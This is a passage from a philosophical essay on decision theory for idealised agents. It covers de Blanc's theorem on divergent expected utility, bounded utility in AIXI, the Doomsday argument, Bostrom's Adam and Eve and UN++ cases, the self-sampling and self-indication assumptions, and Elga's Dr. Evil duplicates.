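Colyvan's method, in which anything that is the same for both policies drops out of the comparison, does not help when the policies differ in their next action, even if the choice is as trivial as which sock to wear. Some computable environments deliver the guaranteed utility only if the agent takes the first policy's action, and otherwise provide some fixed, ordinary future. Others do the same for the second policy's action. By the same argument as before, infinitely many terms of at least 1 favour each policy, so the difference between them has no value either.

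De Blanc's exact conclusions depend on where utility is unbounded:

| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| from above | undefined or +∞ |
| from below | undefined or −∞ |
| in both directions | undefined |

If utility is bounded below but not above, expected utility is +∞, as in the St Petersburg game. If utility is unbounded in both directions, no order of adding the terms gives a finite total, because the terms don't shrink to zero. This is worse than the Pasadena game, where the terms do shrink to zero and adding them in the order of the tosses gives ln 2.

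### Valuing lives instead of perceptions

De Blanc thought that the assumption that utility depends on perceptions was perhaps the most questionable in his paper. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. So the first of the four ways out he lists is to use a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions. His theorem wouldn't apply to such a function, but the expected utility might still fail to converge.

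In the undated draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, Hänni constructs a case in which expected utility fails. The case involves a program that stores a complete record of the agent's observations so far and plays it back. The program then computes m↑↑↑m in a workspace, for some chosen number m. Finally, it runs m↑↑↑m repetitions of a routine that simulates one long, happy human life.

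Everything except m takes a fixed number of bits, C. This number is huge, because it includes the agent's whole history, but it doesn't depend on m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits more. The program's weight is therefore 2^-(C + log₂ m), or 2^-C/m, and the expected number of happy lives is at least

2^-C × (1↑↑↑1/1 + 2↑↑↑2/2 + 3↑↑↑3/3 + …)

The first two terms in the brackets are 1 and 2. The third is a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes, divided by 3. More evidence only makes C larger, and multiplying a divergent sum by a positive constant doesn't make it converge.

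Hänni assumes that twice as many identical lives are worth twice as much, as long as they happen at different times. He also assumes that only part of the program's workspace counts as the real world, which he admits may be a weird metaphysical claim. He thinks one could drop the first assumption by having the program search for worlds with provably high utility. But the program would have to prove that a world is good without simulating it, because the simulations might contain suffering. The argument isn't finished, but it makes this solution look unpromising for anyone who values lives without an upper limit.

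### Which assumption should go?

De Blanc's second way out is a utility function that is unbounded but uncomputable, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. He says that the expected utility of any policy would then be finite. That is right for the prior in his example, where program number i has weight 2^-i and can't produce anything with a complexity much above log₂ i. It is wrong for the universal prior, because one can list infinitely many sequences such that the kth contributes at least about 1/(k log k) to the expected utility, and these contributions sum to infinity. Few people value complexity for its own sake. If an agent wants to see as many dollars or happy people as possible, a program can count them, so the agent's utility function is computable and this way out doesn't apply.

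The third way out is to consider fewer environments. An online post about the 2007 theorem attempted a counterexample this way, by choosing which worlds were consistent with the agent's observations. In the ensuing discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one commenter described a function that matched all the known data, returned −k for every other input k, and was missing from the post's list. The theorem requires every such function to have a positive probability, so the poster conceded. The counterexample would have worked if the agent could give a probability of zero to hypotheses whose only support is that nobody has refuted them. One example in the discussion was that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. Most people ignore that possibility, but an agent that gives it a probability of exactly zero could never come to believe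 it, even if it watched the laws of physics fail on that day.

Another commenter objected to the computable lower bound and thought it easy to "oversell" the result. The bound has to return a number for every program, even though there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce a complete environment. This is a fair point about priors in general, and the theorem might not apply to a prior that doesn't meet the requirement. But the universal prior does meet it, so the objection doesn't help an agent that uses that prior.

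Another objection was that an agent should not add up utility over an infinite future, since we can ignore most things after the heat death of the universe. This objection applies only to the 2009 paper. In the 2007 version, the agent makes a single choice and receives a single number, and the expected-utility sum still diverges.

The essay *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle* rejects the conclusion without identifying a false assumption. It claims that, for any utility function, the contribution of a set of futures to expected utility goes to zero as the probability of the set goes to zero, because very improbable universes are chaotic and their rewards and punishments cancel out. The St Petersburg game is a counterexample. The probability that the game lasts for more than n tosses is 2^-n, which goes to zero as n increases, but for every n those longer games still contribute an infinite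 amount to expected utility. The environments in de Blanc's proof are also not chaotic, since each one replays the past exactly and then carries out a simple plan.

The claim is true if utility is bounded, which is de Blanc's remaining solution and, he suggests, perhaps the simplest. If every outcome has a utility between −M and M, a set of futures with probability p can contribute at most p × M in either direction, and the whole sum lies between −M and M. Standard AIXI already meets this condition because it caps each reward and discounts later ones so that the total can't exceed a fixed number.

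*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) adapts AIXI to a much wider range of goals but requires the utility function to be continuous, so a long enough initial stretch of a history determines its utility to within any desired margin. Because the agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions in each cycle, a continuous utility function must be bounded, and de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply.

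Wyeth and Hutter need more than bounded utility to guarantee that a best policy exists. They describe an environment in which the agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button. If it first presses the button in cycle t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, with no penalty for delay. No policy can earn more than 1, and every policy has a definite expected utility. But pressing the button one cycle later is always slightly better, and never pressing it earns nothing, so there is no best policy.

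## What follows from reasoning as a random observer?

Pascal's mugging and de Blanc's theorems depend on utilities that can grow without limit. An agent that uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can make equally strange choices even when the stakes aren't very large, because SSA changes the probabilities. Under SSA, a person's place in history is evidence about how many people will ever live.

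### The Doomsday argument

Your birth rank is your position among all humans in order of birth. Bostrom takes yours to be about 60 billion and compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that, after considering asteroids, nuclear war and other threats, you give the smaller total a probability of only 5%.

On SSA, you were equally likely to have any rank from first to last. The chance of your actual rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is, a difference of a factor of 1,000. Bayes's rule gives

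P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

Taking your birth rank into account raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. The reasoning is the same as in the Incubator, where finding yourself in cell 1 suggested that the other ninety-nine cells were empty. Several people arrived at this argument independently, and *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* names Carter, Gott and Leslie as perhaps the best-known sources.

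The conclusion is weaker than the name suggests, because humanity could still last for a very long time with a small population, or evolve into beings outside the reference class. Bostrom also assumes that humans are the only observers. If there are many other civilisations, a larger human population makes it more likely that you would be human, which offsets the shift. The self-indication assumption also cancels the shift, as it did in the Incubator.

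The 98% figure isn't obviously absurd, and Leslie accepts the argument. Bostrom's other cases are harder to accept because the people in them act on the same reasoning.

### Eve, Adam and the deer

In Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve are the first two humans and the only observers. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. The serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives, they will turn out to have been the first two of billions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. If she doesn't, they were bound to be the first two.

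Suppose that a child would mean two billion people in total and that the ordinary chance of pregnancy is 1/2. On SSA, the probability of being one of the first two is 1 without a child and 10^-9 with one, so

P(child | among the first two) = (0.5 × 10^-9) / (0.5 × 10^-9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10^-9

Medical statistics wouldn't change Eve's mind. Bostrom supposes she has plenty of them, from a population of lobotomised humans who don't belong to her reference class, but these statistics are already included in the 1/2. Leslie thinks Eve should still worry, because SSA works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can ask what Eve should believe if she knows her world is deterministic.

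Lazy Adam is stranger. Adam is tired of hunting, and the couple now have a foolproof way to produce a child. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. With the same population figures, the odds of a deer become

(1/10,000 × 1) : (9,999/10,000 × 10^-9) ≈ 100,000 : 1

Suppose Adam plans to rest and wait, and values a morning's rest at 1 and expulsion from Eden at −1,000. On the ordinary odds, the plan has an expected utility of about −999. On SSA, its expected utility is about 0.99, so he should adopt it.

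In a third version, Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve later decides that the top card should be the queen of spades. The couple resolve to have a child if it is any other card. They should then give odds of about 20 million to one that the queen is on top, even though Adam shuffled the cards before they made this resolution.

None of these cases has the structure of Pascal's mugging. In the mugging, naming a larger number raised the stakes much faster than it lowered the probability. Here the probability of having a child falls in proportion to the number of descendants. Adam's utilities also run only from −1,000 to 1, so bounding his utility function would make no difference.

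### Does the plan bring the deer?

Adam seems able to summon deer by willpower. Bostrom replies that the plan indicates a deer without causing one, just as a falling barometer indicates rain. He also considers an outside observer who knows all the impersonal facts that Adam knows but doesn't belong to the reference class. This observer has no birth rank to explain, so she gives the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000, even after hearing about the plan.

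Bostrom uses David Lewis's account of counterfactuals to work out what would have happened if Adam had adopted the plan. We imagine a world where he adopts it, but where the laws and the history up to that morning are otherwise as close as possible to those of the real world. The deer in that world are wherever they would have been anyway, so almost certainly none turns up. Adam can follow this argument, but he can't use it, because he doesn't know that billions of people will come after him. If he knew that we would exist, he would be certain that no deer was coming, since we could exist only if he had a child.

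This answers the charge of magic, but Adam still confidently expects a deer that won't come. Bostrom says that any probabilistic method misleads people in unusual circumstances, and the first two humans are in extremely unusual ones. He thinks we should judge SSA by its overall performance, and in his dungeon of blue and red cells, most prisoners who use it reach the right answer. He concedes that judging it this way is more complicated when the number of observers is uncertain.

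If an Adam adopts the plan in each of 10,000 Edens, a deer turns up in one of them on average. All 10,000 Adams expect a deer, so about 9,999 of them are wrong. Those 9,999 would have been right if they had used the ordinary odds and expected no deer.

A defender of SSA could keep score differently, by taking the fraction of each Eden's inhabitants who are right and averaging the fractions. In the 9,999 populous Edens, the descendants know that no deer came, so the couple's mistake costs only a billionth of the score. In the remaining Eden the couple are the entire population, and their being right raises the score from 0 to 1. SSA wins easily on this count. But Adam wants to know whether he will eat today, and it is no comfort to him that he makes up a negligible fraction of humanity if he is wrong. (Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory makes the choice between such ways of counting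 depend on what the agent values.)

### A government that promises to multiply

We live after Adam, so we know his plan fails. In UN++, Bostrom puts our descendants in Adam's position. In 2100, an all-powerful, extremely stable world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that if a burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by some large factor, and it will do this for every burst.

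Take one burst and a factor of 1,000. If the burst comes, the birth ranks of the people alive in 2100 are 1,000 times less likely than if it doesn't. So

P(no burst | plan) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.99

The plan raises the chance of escaping the burst from 10% to about 99%. With ten independent bursts, it raises the chance that none arrives from one in 10 billion to about 91%, but the government has to be able to multiply humanity by 10^30 if all ten arrive.

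Bostrom rejects the objection that, if SSA is right, we already have the power to stop gamma-ray bursts because we could set up such a government. He says the probability of a burst *given that* we adopt the plan is low, but it doesn't follow that adopting the plan *would* prevent a burst. If we never adopt it, we can go on believing that it wouldn't have worked.

*Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* also argues that anyone who accepts SSA should think this situation very unlikely to arise. If the government carries out the plan, either the bursts mysteriously fail to come or we are among the very first of a vast number of people. Suppose the resolution has a 50% chance of passing on political grounds alone. In the single-burst case, your birth rank is only 0.1009 times as likely if the resolution passes as if it fails, so its chance of passing drops to about 9%. This makes the situation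 rarer, but predicting a vote from the frequency of gamma-ray bursts is itself odd.

Milan Ćirković suggested that real people could never be certain enough of the conditions for these results to apply. They would have to be sure that the government would keep its promise and that there were no aliens anywhere. Even a 10% chance that the government won't build the colonies after a burst lowers the probability of escaping from 99% to about 52%. That is still far above the original 10%, which supports Bostrom's reply that realistic numbers make the weirdness harder to see but don't remove it.

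### Should the government adopt the plan?

Suppose that a burst has a utility of −100 and that building the colonies afterwards would cost another 20. (This leaves out any value in the lives of the extra people.) Evidential and causal decision theorists would calculate as follows:

| | Adopt the plan | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.009 × −120 ≈ −1 | 0.9 × −100 = −90 |
| Causal | 0.9 × −120 = −108 | 0.9 × −100 = −90 |

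They disagree for the same reason they disagreed about smoking. Adopting the plan is strong evidence that no burst will come, but it can't prevent one and only adds an expense if one does.

This assumes that the plan has no causal influence on the bursts. But on some theories of causation, a long enough run of cancelled bursts would amount to a causal connection. The government then doesn't know whether it has the power to stop them, and its decision is evidence about that. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think it has the power and should adopt the plan; otherwise it has no such reason and shouldn't. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem", because the government should choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose.

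Adam can face the same problem without an unusual theory of causation. His plan gives him a morning's rest whether or not a deer comes, so it is worthwhile if he is already confident that one will. If he expects to go hunting, he gives the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming and should hunt. But if he is sure, to within about one in ten million, that he will adopt the plan, he already expects the deer and, on the figures above, should adopt it. Causal decision theory therefore doesn't reliably prevent this problem for an agent whose beliefs come from SSA.

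Bostrom compares UN++ with the Meta-Newcomb problem, in which an initial guess has the opposite effect. Box A contains $1,000, and you can take either box B alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in B if and only if you take B alone, but you don't know whether he acts on a prediction or waits to see your choice. An equally reliable second predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after you choose, or you will take only B and he has already acted. A causal theorist who expects to take both boxes should take B alone, because the choice will determine what is in B, while one who expects to take B alone should take both, because the contents are already fixed. Either initial guess therefore gives the causal theorist a reason to abandon it.

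### Quantum Joe and known chances

Joe is alone in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs one of the ten digits, each with a chance of 1/10. Any digit except zero triggers a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him, while a zero destroys the machine and leaves him the only observer there will ever be. On SSA, the probability of a zero is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 0.999

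Joe knows the physics perfectly, and it gives a chance of 10%, so his credence seems to violate Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know the objective chance of an event, you should believe in the event to that degree. Lewis made an exception for people with "inadmissible" information, such as having already seen the result. Bostrom says that Joe's knowledge of his own position in the species is inadmissible too, because it is personal and objective chances summarise impersonal facts.

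But Joe would know that he was the first observer whatever the device was about to do, so it is hard to see how this gives him any information about the result. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) develops a version of Lewis's principle on which it gives him none. On this version, known chances should determine your beliefs when you know exactly who and when you are, because people who use chances normally know this. Joe does know this, so he should expect a zero with a probability of 10%.

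Thomas applies this to a Doomsday case in which humanity is equally likely to end after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. On SSA, learning this multiplies the odds of an early end by a million. Thomas says that the probability of an early end should be 1/2 after you learn your rank. By Bayes's rule, you should then have favored a late end by about a million to one beforehand. Thomas admits that this is "ridiculously" confident, but having no idea who or when you are is already a ridiculous position to be in.

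He also points out that few people are in that position. If you know that the threat to humanity lies in the future, you have already ruled out being born after it, so learning your exact birth rank should hardly affect you.

Thomas's main argument requires objective chances, but there may be no objective chance of a particular theory of physics being true, only a judgement of how plausible it is. If somebody judges two such theories equally plausible before considering who they are, the Doomsday shift still follows. Thomas replies that we have little idea what is plausible before we consider who we are, and that our ordinary judgements already assume our place in the world.

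### A narrower reference class

Bostrom's own remedy is to keep SSA and change the reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, he divides observers' lives into brief stretches called observer-moments. He proposes that you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all those in its reference class, and he allows different moments to have different reference classes.

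He tests this on a small version of the Incubator thought experiment. If a coin falls heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it falls tails, it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. Suppose you see that your beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one class, moments of seeing a black beard make up 1/4 of the class on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If moments of seeing a black beard form their own class, they make up all of it either way, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

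Eve's case works the same way. Her descendants know that she conceived, so Bostrom can put them in a different reference class from Eve while she is still wondering. Her early birth rank is then unsurprising whether or not she conceives, so the chance of pregnancy stays at 1/2.

The simplest rule is to include in the reference class only observer-moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Bostrom rejects this rule because it would stop cosmologists from testing some of their theories. Suppose one theory implies a huge universe in which most observers measure the physical constants as we do, while another implies that only a few deluded observers do. Our measurements ought to favour the first theory. But if the class contains only observers who see what we see, all of them get our measurements under either theory, so the measurements can't favour one over the other. The class therefore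 has to be wide enough to let cosmologists test such theories, but still narrow enough to avoid the problem in Eve's case.

Many classes fit between those limits, and choosing among them is the *reference-class problem*. Bostrom requires the members to be "relevantly similar", but he doesn't define relevance exactly, and he suspects that "a subjective factor" will remain. He compares this factor to the freedom reasonable people have in choosing an ordinary prior. In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he adds that the more scientific uses of the theory place weaker requirements on how one defines the class.

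The comparison with ordinary priors is only partly apt, because people with different ordinary priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. Adam and a twin who prefers a different reference class could share all their evidence and values and still disagree about whether to go hunting. One reason Bostrom rejects the wide class is that it gives Adam and Eve absurd advice. This is a reasonable way to choose a theory, but the narrower class then can't independently explain why the advice is wrong. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further, arguing that purely self-locating probabilities aren't objective enough for scientific reasoning.

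### Two proposals from 2026

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of reference class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion if the class is large enough. They judge a hypothesis by the probability that a particular reasoner, Alice, exists, multiplied by the probability of drawing her at random from the class. If Alice was born in Wales and wonders how its population compares with that of the United States, her birth there favours Wales having a high share of their combined population. They conclude that widening the class to the UK and North America changes only the description, not the answer, because the Welsh share of this larger total equals the UK share multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK.

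For Eve, the choice of reference class still seems to matter. Suppose she knows that 2 trillion observers live on other planets. If her class contains only humans, having a child makes her position a billion times less likely. If it includes the aliens, she is one of about 2 trillion observers without a child and one of about 2.002 trillion with one, so the chance of pregnancy stays near 1/2. Splitting the shares doesn't help, because humanity's share of all observers depends on whether she has a child. Brewer and colleagues give intuitive arguments for their claim and leave the formal theory for later work.

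Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, return to the narrowest class. They want to avoid arbitrary decisions, such as whether Neanderthals are enough like us to count, so they include only observers who share exactly the same current beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. They also weight each possible universe by the number of such observers it contains. Whether or not Eve conceives, there is one observer with her current beliefs, so her odds don't change, and neither do Adam's or Joe's.

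The weighting also helps with one of Bostrom's objections to the narrowest class. He describes a world of three rooms that contain either two people with black beards and one with a white beard, or the reverse. The two arrangements are equally likely, and you find that your beard is black. Bostrom thinks the first arrangement should then have a probability of 2/3, but the narrowest class gives 1/2. If the arrangements are two possible outcomes of a single theory, the weighting counts two observers like you in the first and one in the second, which gives 2/3.

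The drawback is that an agent has to favour universes that contain many copies of itself. Thomas's view has a similar consequence. If the 100 quadrillion people in his larger population were a million sets of duplicates of the smaller one, nobody could tell which set they belonged to, and he would have to be extremely confident that the larger population was real. He accepts this, and notes that he can still trust the chances for an ordinary coin toss, as long as the expected number of his duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

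## Can adding observers or copies sway an agent?

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers, exactly cancels the Doomsday shift. In Bostrom's example, SIA multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, and learning your birth rank divides them by 1,000 again. For a total of N people,

P(N | you exist and have your rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

and the smaller total is back at 5%. Eve's chance of pregnancy returns to 1/2 in the same way, and the chance of Adam's deer to 1 in 10,000. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, credit Dennis Dieks with the idea and Kopf and colleagues with the first proof that the cancellation is exact.

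Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that existing is evidence for a large population by comparing it to taking part in an experiment. You are one of a vast pool of volunteers, each waiting alone. The experimenter tosses a fair coin and takes ten volunteers on heads or a thousand on tails. If she picks them at random, she is 100 times more likely to pick you on tails, so being picked should make you 99% sure of tails. If she promised you a place beforehand, being in the experiment is no evidence about the coin. Olum thinks existing is like the random draw, because the experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, the number she takes on heads, whereas everybody who exists can reason about their existence in the same way.

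He also points out a strange jump in the probabilities given by the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Suppose a fair coin toss creates 10 billion people on tails and a smaller number on heads. On SSA, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 as the smaller number falls to one, then drops to 0 when the number reaches zero, because you couldn't have existed if the coin had landed heads. On SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly as the number shrinks.

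The comparison works only if possible people are like volunteers in a waiting room. Bostrom and Ćirković find this implausible and see little in SIA's favour except that it removes results like Adam's deer.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Their main objection is a case Bostrom devised. In 2100, physicists consider two candidate theories of everything equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says that his own existence makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

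Olum accepts that the philosopher is right. He imagines that everyone agrees on a theory in which universes of both sizes exist. Almost all observers would then live in the large ones, so the philosopher should be confident that he lives in a large one too. Olum thinks the philosopher should be just as confident if only one of the two universes exists.

A crank's theory worries him more. Suppose somebody claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". The chance that every reputable scientist is wrong to dismiss this is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100), so on SIA the crank is almost certainly right. To avoid this, Olum suggests that the prior probability of a theory might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. He argues that we already treat promises this way. If you won't give a stranger a dollar in return for $10 tomorrow, you must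 think the chance of payment is below 10%. If you still refuse when he offers $10 million, you must think it is below one in 10 million. (Olum wrote this seven years before Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging.)

Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, not theories with little matter, and that cosmologists aren't reluctant to believe in enormous universes. They also change the example to make a penalty on size irrelevant, so that both theories describe universes of the same size but observers are a trillion times more densely packed in one of them.

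Penalising the number of observers directly would solve this, but it would also exactly cancel the extra weight from SIA, so learning your birth rank would bring back the Doomsday shift.

### Betting against the laboratory

The physicists offer the philosopher a bet on the new experiment. They will pay him $1,000 if it favours the crowded theory, and he will pay them $10,000 if it favours the sparse one. The experiment gives a misleading result one time in a million. He accepts and loses, and they offer him the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

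The first result divided his odds by a million, but they are still a million to one in favour of the crowded theory. He concludes that the laboratory has made its one-in-a-million error. As he sees it, the repeat will favour the sparse theory only if that theory is true or the laboratory makes a second error. Each has about a one-in-a-million chance, so he should be willing to risk up to $500 million to win $1,000.

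| Results favouring the sparse theory | Philosopher's odds, crowded to sparse | Physicists' odds, crowded to sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^12 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 10^6 to 1 | 1 to 10^6 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10^12 |
| 3 | 1 to 10^6 | 1 to 10^18 |

If he loses again, he has even odds, so he declines a third bet, having lost $20,000. He still updates on evidence under SIA, but he needs three results to become as confident as the physicists were after one.

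Bostrom and Ćirković say he is making a fool of himself. Whether that's fair depends on which philosophers we count. Suppose one universe of each kind exists and the same scene happens throughout both. For every philosopher in the sparse universe there are a trillion in the crowded one, and about a million of those see a misleading result. So nearly everyone who sees a result for the sparse theory is right to bet against it. But if only one universe exists, there is an even chance that it is the sparse one, where almost every philosopher who takes the first bet loses. This is much the same as the dispute over how to score Adam's predictions.

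In the philosopher's case, the crowded theory starts with a probability of 1/2 and the stakes are ordinary, so it isn't a Pascal's mugging. The crank's theory comes closer. It starts with a tiny probability, which the number of copies more than offsets, as the payoff does in a mugging. But in a mugging the agent still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, whereas an agent who uses SIA becomes almost certain that the crank is right.

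People still disagree about the case. Brewer and colleagues treat it as a problem for SIA. They think a rival method, full non-indexical conditioning, gives a similar result about life on other planets. In that method, you judge each theory by how likely it makes the existence of somebody with exactly your memories. By contrast, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

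### When the total is infinite

SIA produces weights, and to turn them into probabilities we have to divide by their total. If p_n is the probability of a population of n before we apply SIA, then

P(n) = n × p_n / (p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + …)

The denominator is the expected population. In *SIA fears expected infinity*, Stuart Armstrong points out that SIA works only if this sum is finite. A commenter gives two arguments that the sum is infinite under a universal prior.

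In a rough calculation, specifying a population of n takes about K(n) bits, so a world of that size has a weight of about 2^-K(n). For most numbers, which have no short description, this is roughly 1/(n × log n × log log n × …). Multiplying by the number of observers, n, leaves 1/(log n × log log n × …), and these terms add up to infinity. Numbers with short descriptions contribute much larger terms. If 3↑↑↑↑3 takes 50 bits to specify, the world with that many observers alone contributes about 2^-50 × 3↑↑↑↑3.

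The second argument uses only one hypothesis. Suppose the population is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, as in the St Petersburg game. A short program can compute these probabilities, so the universal prior gives the hypothesis some positive weight, p. The hypothesis therefore adds p × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) to the expected population, making it infinite.

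Counting only exact copies of yourself doesn't help. If one program generates your whole life so far, a slightly longer one can generate it n times. Nothing you've observed could count against the longer program, since every copy has observed the same things.

Without a finite total, the agent can't calculate the probability of rain, because it would be one infinite sum divided by another. A cap on population would fix this, but nearly all the probability would then go to the largest worlds below the cap. The reader asks what could justify any particular cap, though he suspects that few decisions depend on whether there are 3↑↑↑3 galaxies or 4↑↑↑↑4. But the largest worlds need not be otherwise ordinary, because a program that makes a vast number of copies of you can also give them any computable future.

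Another comment turns the problem into a choice. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and wake her k times with probability 6/(π²k²), erasing her memory after each waking. There is a 61% chance that they wake her only once. Each time, she chooses between a ticket that pays a googolplex dollars if this is the only waking and one that pays $1 if it isn't. Always taking the first is worth about 0.61 googolplex dollars. Always taking the second is worth

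0.61 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) = ∞

dollars, so an agent that maximises expected winnings takes the second and will probably get nothing. SIA leads to the same choice, because it gives a single waking a probability of zero. As in the St Petersburg game, no single outcome is responsible. The second ticket's expected winnings overtake the first's only when we include the possibility of more than e^googolplex wakings.

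Even a finite expected population may not make expected utility finite. If p_n is proportional to 1/n³, SIA gives definite probabilities, proportional to 1/n². But the expected population under these new probabilities is infinite, so an agent that values every life equally still has no finite expected utility.

Armstrong proposes to stop treating probabilities as fundamental and ask directly which decisions are best. He is also tempted to require bounded utility. The reader proposes a utility function that gives most weight to the agent's family and friends and very little to distant civilisations. An agent with this function would pay a cent for a coupon that pays $1 million if Earth is the only inhabited planet, which looks more like an SSA bet than an SIA one.

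But bounded utility isn't enough if the agent keeps SIA. It solved de Blanc's problem because the probabilities there already added up to a finite total, and here they don't. Other defenders of SIA reply that huge numbers also cause trouble for expected utility theory and for any ethics that adds up the value of lives, yet people still find both useful. That is a fair reply from someone who applies SIA only to small puzzles like the Incubator, but an agent with a universal prior can't do that, because its prior includes the enormous worlds whatever it is deciding.

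### Dr. Evil and his duplicates

Copies can influence an agent even if it knows exactly how many there are. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon that nobody can attack. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message and having experiences indistinguishable from his own. It will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

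Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to the duplicate, but he can't tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and surrender, because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. The equal probabilities follow from a principle Elga calls Indifference: if two people in the same world are in subjectively indistinguishable states, you should think it equally likely that you are either one. The principle doesn't imply that you are probably a brain in a vat, because that hypothesis usually describes a different world from the one you think you live in.

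To defend the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. After Al falls asleep, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what the person who wakes should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. It is still 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. It is still 10% if he learns that either the coin fell heads and he is Al, or it fell tails and he is the duplicate.

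The second and third claims imply that "tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" are equally probable. Adding the first claim gives the same result for heads, so he has an even chance of being Al. Elga supports the third claim with a variation in which only one person wakes, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes knew the odds beforehand and, according to Elga, has learned nothing about the coin since.

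The pressure to surrender grows with the number of duplicates. A more determined villain might value destroying the Earth at 5,000, torture at −100 and surrender at 0. With n duplicates, his expected utility from refusing is (5,000 − 100n)/(n + 1).

| Duplicates | Chance that he is one | Expected utility of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2,450 |
| 10 | 91% | 364 |
| 50 | 98% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | −95 |

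With more than 50 duplicates, he should surrender. The case fails the first condition for a Pascal's mugging, because even with one duplicate his chance of being threatened is 1/2. Adding duplicates raises that chance but doesn't make the torture worse, so the expected utility of refusing never falls below −100.

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own and arranging to torture them if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. With the utilities in the table, the Force would always need at least 50 more brains than Dr. Evil, and the Earth's survival would depend on which side could make them faster.

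### Is ignorance a reason for equal odds?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Al faces uncertainty, because he has no such reason to give a 1/2 probability to being Al. Weatherson thinks a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, describes this better. The range is the same for Al and the duplicate, so it doesn't favour either.

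He also rejects the step in which only one person wakes. In his analogy, Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She then learns that Mack's horse has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she is as uncertain about the die as she is about the race, and no longer confident that the chance of a 2 is one in six. Similarly, whoever wakes learns that the coin fell heads if and only if he is Al. If he can't assign a definite probability to being Al, he may no longer be able to assign one to heads.

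Another of Weatherson's objections uses infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan. The number on each duplicate's left leg identifies which duplicate she is, and the number on her right leg is how many times Dr. Evil has wiped her memory. Both can be any whole number from zero up, and she can't see either. Whichever number she learned first, Indifference would make her certain that the other was larger. If the left number was 57, for example, only 58 of the infinitely many possible values for the right number would not be larger.

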